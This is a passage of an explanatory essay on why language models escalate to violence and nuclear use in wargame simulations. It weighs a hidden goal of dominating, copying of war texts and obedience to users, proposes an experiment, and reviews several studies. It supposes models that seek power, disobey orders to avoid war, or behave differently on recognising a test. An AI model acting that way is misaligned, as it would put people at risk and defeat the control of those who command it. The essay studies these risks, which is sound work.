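Yet the rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side was slowly losing. On the narrow definition of alignment, a commander who wanted to win that game could call GPT-5.2 misaligned for holding back, while its developer might call the same behaviour a success.

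Copying and misalignment can also overlap. If engineers wanted a careful adviser and training produced a character from a war novel, the model has learned the wrong objective, much as the truck-finder did. The distinction still matters because different training texts might stop the copying without changing a model that seeks power.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could take one crisis and change its goal, its rules and its appearance separately. The three explanations predict different results.

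| Change to the game | Hidden goal of dominating | Copying texts | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the model to avoid war, even at the cost of territory | It still escalates when that would give it an advantage | Escalation falls somewhat, but returns in familiar stories | Escalation nearly stops |
| Make escalation lose territory, and tell the model so | It looks for another way to dominate | Little change | Escalation nearly stops |
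| Keep the goal and rules, but replace states and weapons with abstract pieces | Little change | A large change | Little change |

Engineers could check the second explanation directly by training two copies of a small model, one on histories of crises that ended in compromise and the other on histories of escalation, and then having both play the same game. Each copy would need to play many times, because the answers vary so much between runs. The result could also be unreliable if a model recognised the test.

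Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment, but several studies have tried parts of it.

### What happens when the prompt or the goal changes

If the danger lies mainly in human choices, a model should become more or less aggressive as its users' instructions change. The misalignment account predicts that a model will sometimes escalate even when clearly told not to, especially under pressure.

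Elbaum and Panter offer the best support for the first prediction. They reran the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting. The model's average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and it stopped launching nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

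Making the model's choice of words less random also cut the score by 48 per cent, without any change of instructions. A good part of the original escalation may therefore have been noise rather than obedience or a hidden goal. Even with the new prompt, the score on the last day was still well above zero. The study covers one small model in ten games per setting and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their other objectives.

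Other results fit the human-choice prediction less well. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, no model's average score changed significantly. But GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions, so the goals seem to have caused some of its worst behaviour. The prompt still included descriptions of old rivalries, however, and ten games could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect.

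In a game run by Lamparth and colleagues, the president gave three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Even though they included avoiding escalation, adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The models may have followed the president's ranking by putting the first priority ahead of the third, or they may have handled the conflict between them badly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers added all three priorities together.

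Pressure had a smaller effect in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. Sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The sentences changed the situation but not the goal, so their effect is weak evidence about whether a model would obey an order to avoid war. The study that Fujimoto and Benz describe comes closer to testing this and favours the misalignment account, though their summary does not give the rate of disobedience.

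The results suggest that users can greatly change a model's behaviour but can't reliably predict the direction, which gives some support to both accounts. The people who write a prompt are responsible for the goal they put in it, but the president's advisers could not have known from reading his priorities that these would make GPT-3.5 quicker to shoot. The method that Elbaum and Panter recommend also depends on the officer wanting to avoid a war. Fifty words asking for aggression might work just as well, though they did not test this.
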